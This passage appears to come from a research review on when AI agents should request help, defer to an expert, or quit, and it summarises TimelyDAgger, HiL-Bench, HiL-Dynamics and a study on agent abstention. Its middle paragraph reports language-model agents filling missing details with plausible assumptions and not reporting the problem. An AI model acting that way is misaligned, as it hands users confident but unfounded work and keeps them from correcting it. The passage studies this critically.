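*TimelyDAgger* (2026) separates two decisions that most request rules combine: which runs need an expert and when the expert should take over. In CoinRun, a rule that requests help at the wall may select the right runs but bring the expert in too late. The paper compares timing rules on the same selection of runs with the same number of expert actions, and ranks them by how much their examples improve the robot after further training. Because this ranking measures learning, the best time to collect an example could be later than the last safe time to intervene. A robot near a hazard would need a separate limit on how long the expert may wait.

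Language-model agents can also be confidently wrong about whether they need help. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading agents solved up to 89% of complex tasks with complete information, but as few as 4% when a few critical details were missing. The agents filled the gaps with plausible assumptions instead of reporting a problem. A follow-up, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), reports that even with a tool for asking a human, coding agents given partial information solved at most about 30% of tasks in at least one of three attempts, compared with 80–90% with full information. These agents are much more capable than the CoinRun agent, so being more skilled at a task does not by itself teach an agent when it needs help.

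If nobody is available to answer, an agent can stop instead. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested this with 12 language models in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* and found that agents were safer when they could quit tasks they weren't confident about. As with asking for help, the agent must recognize that it is in trouble before it can decide to quit, and quitting protects only where stopping is safe.
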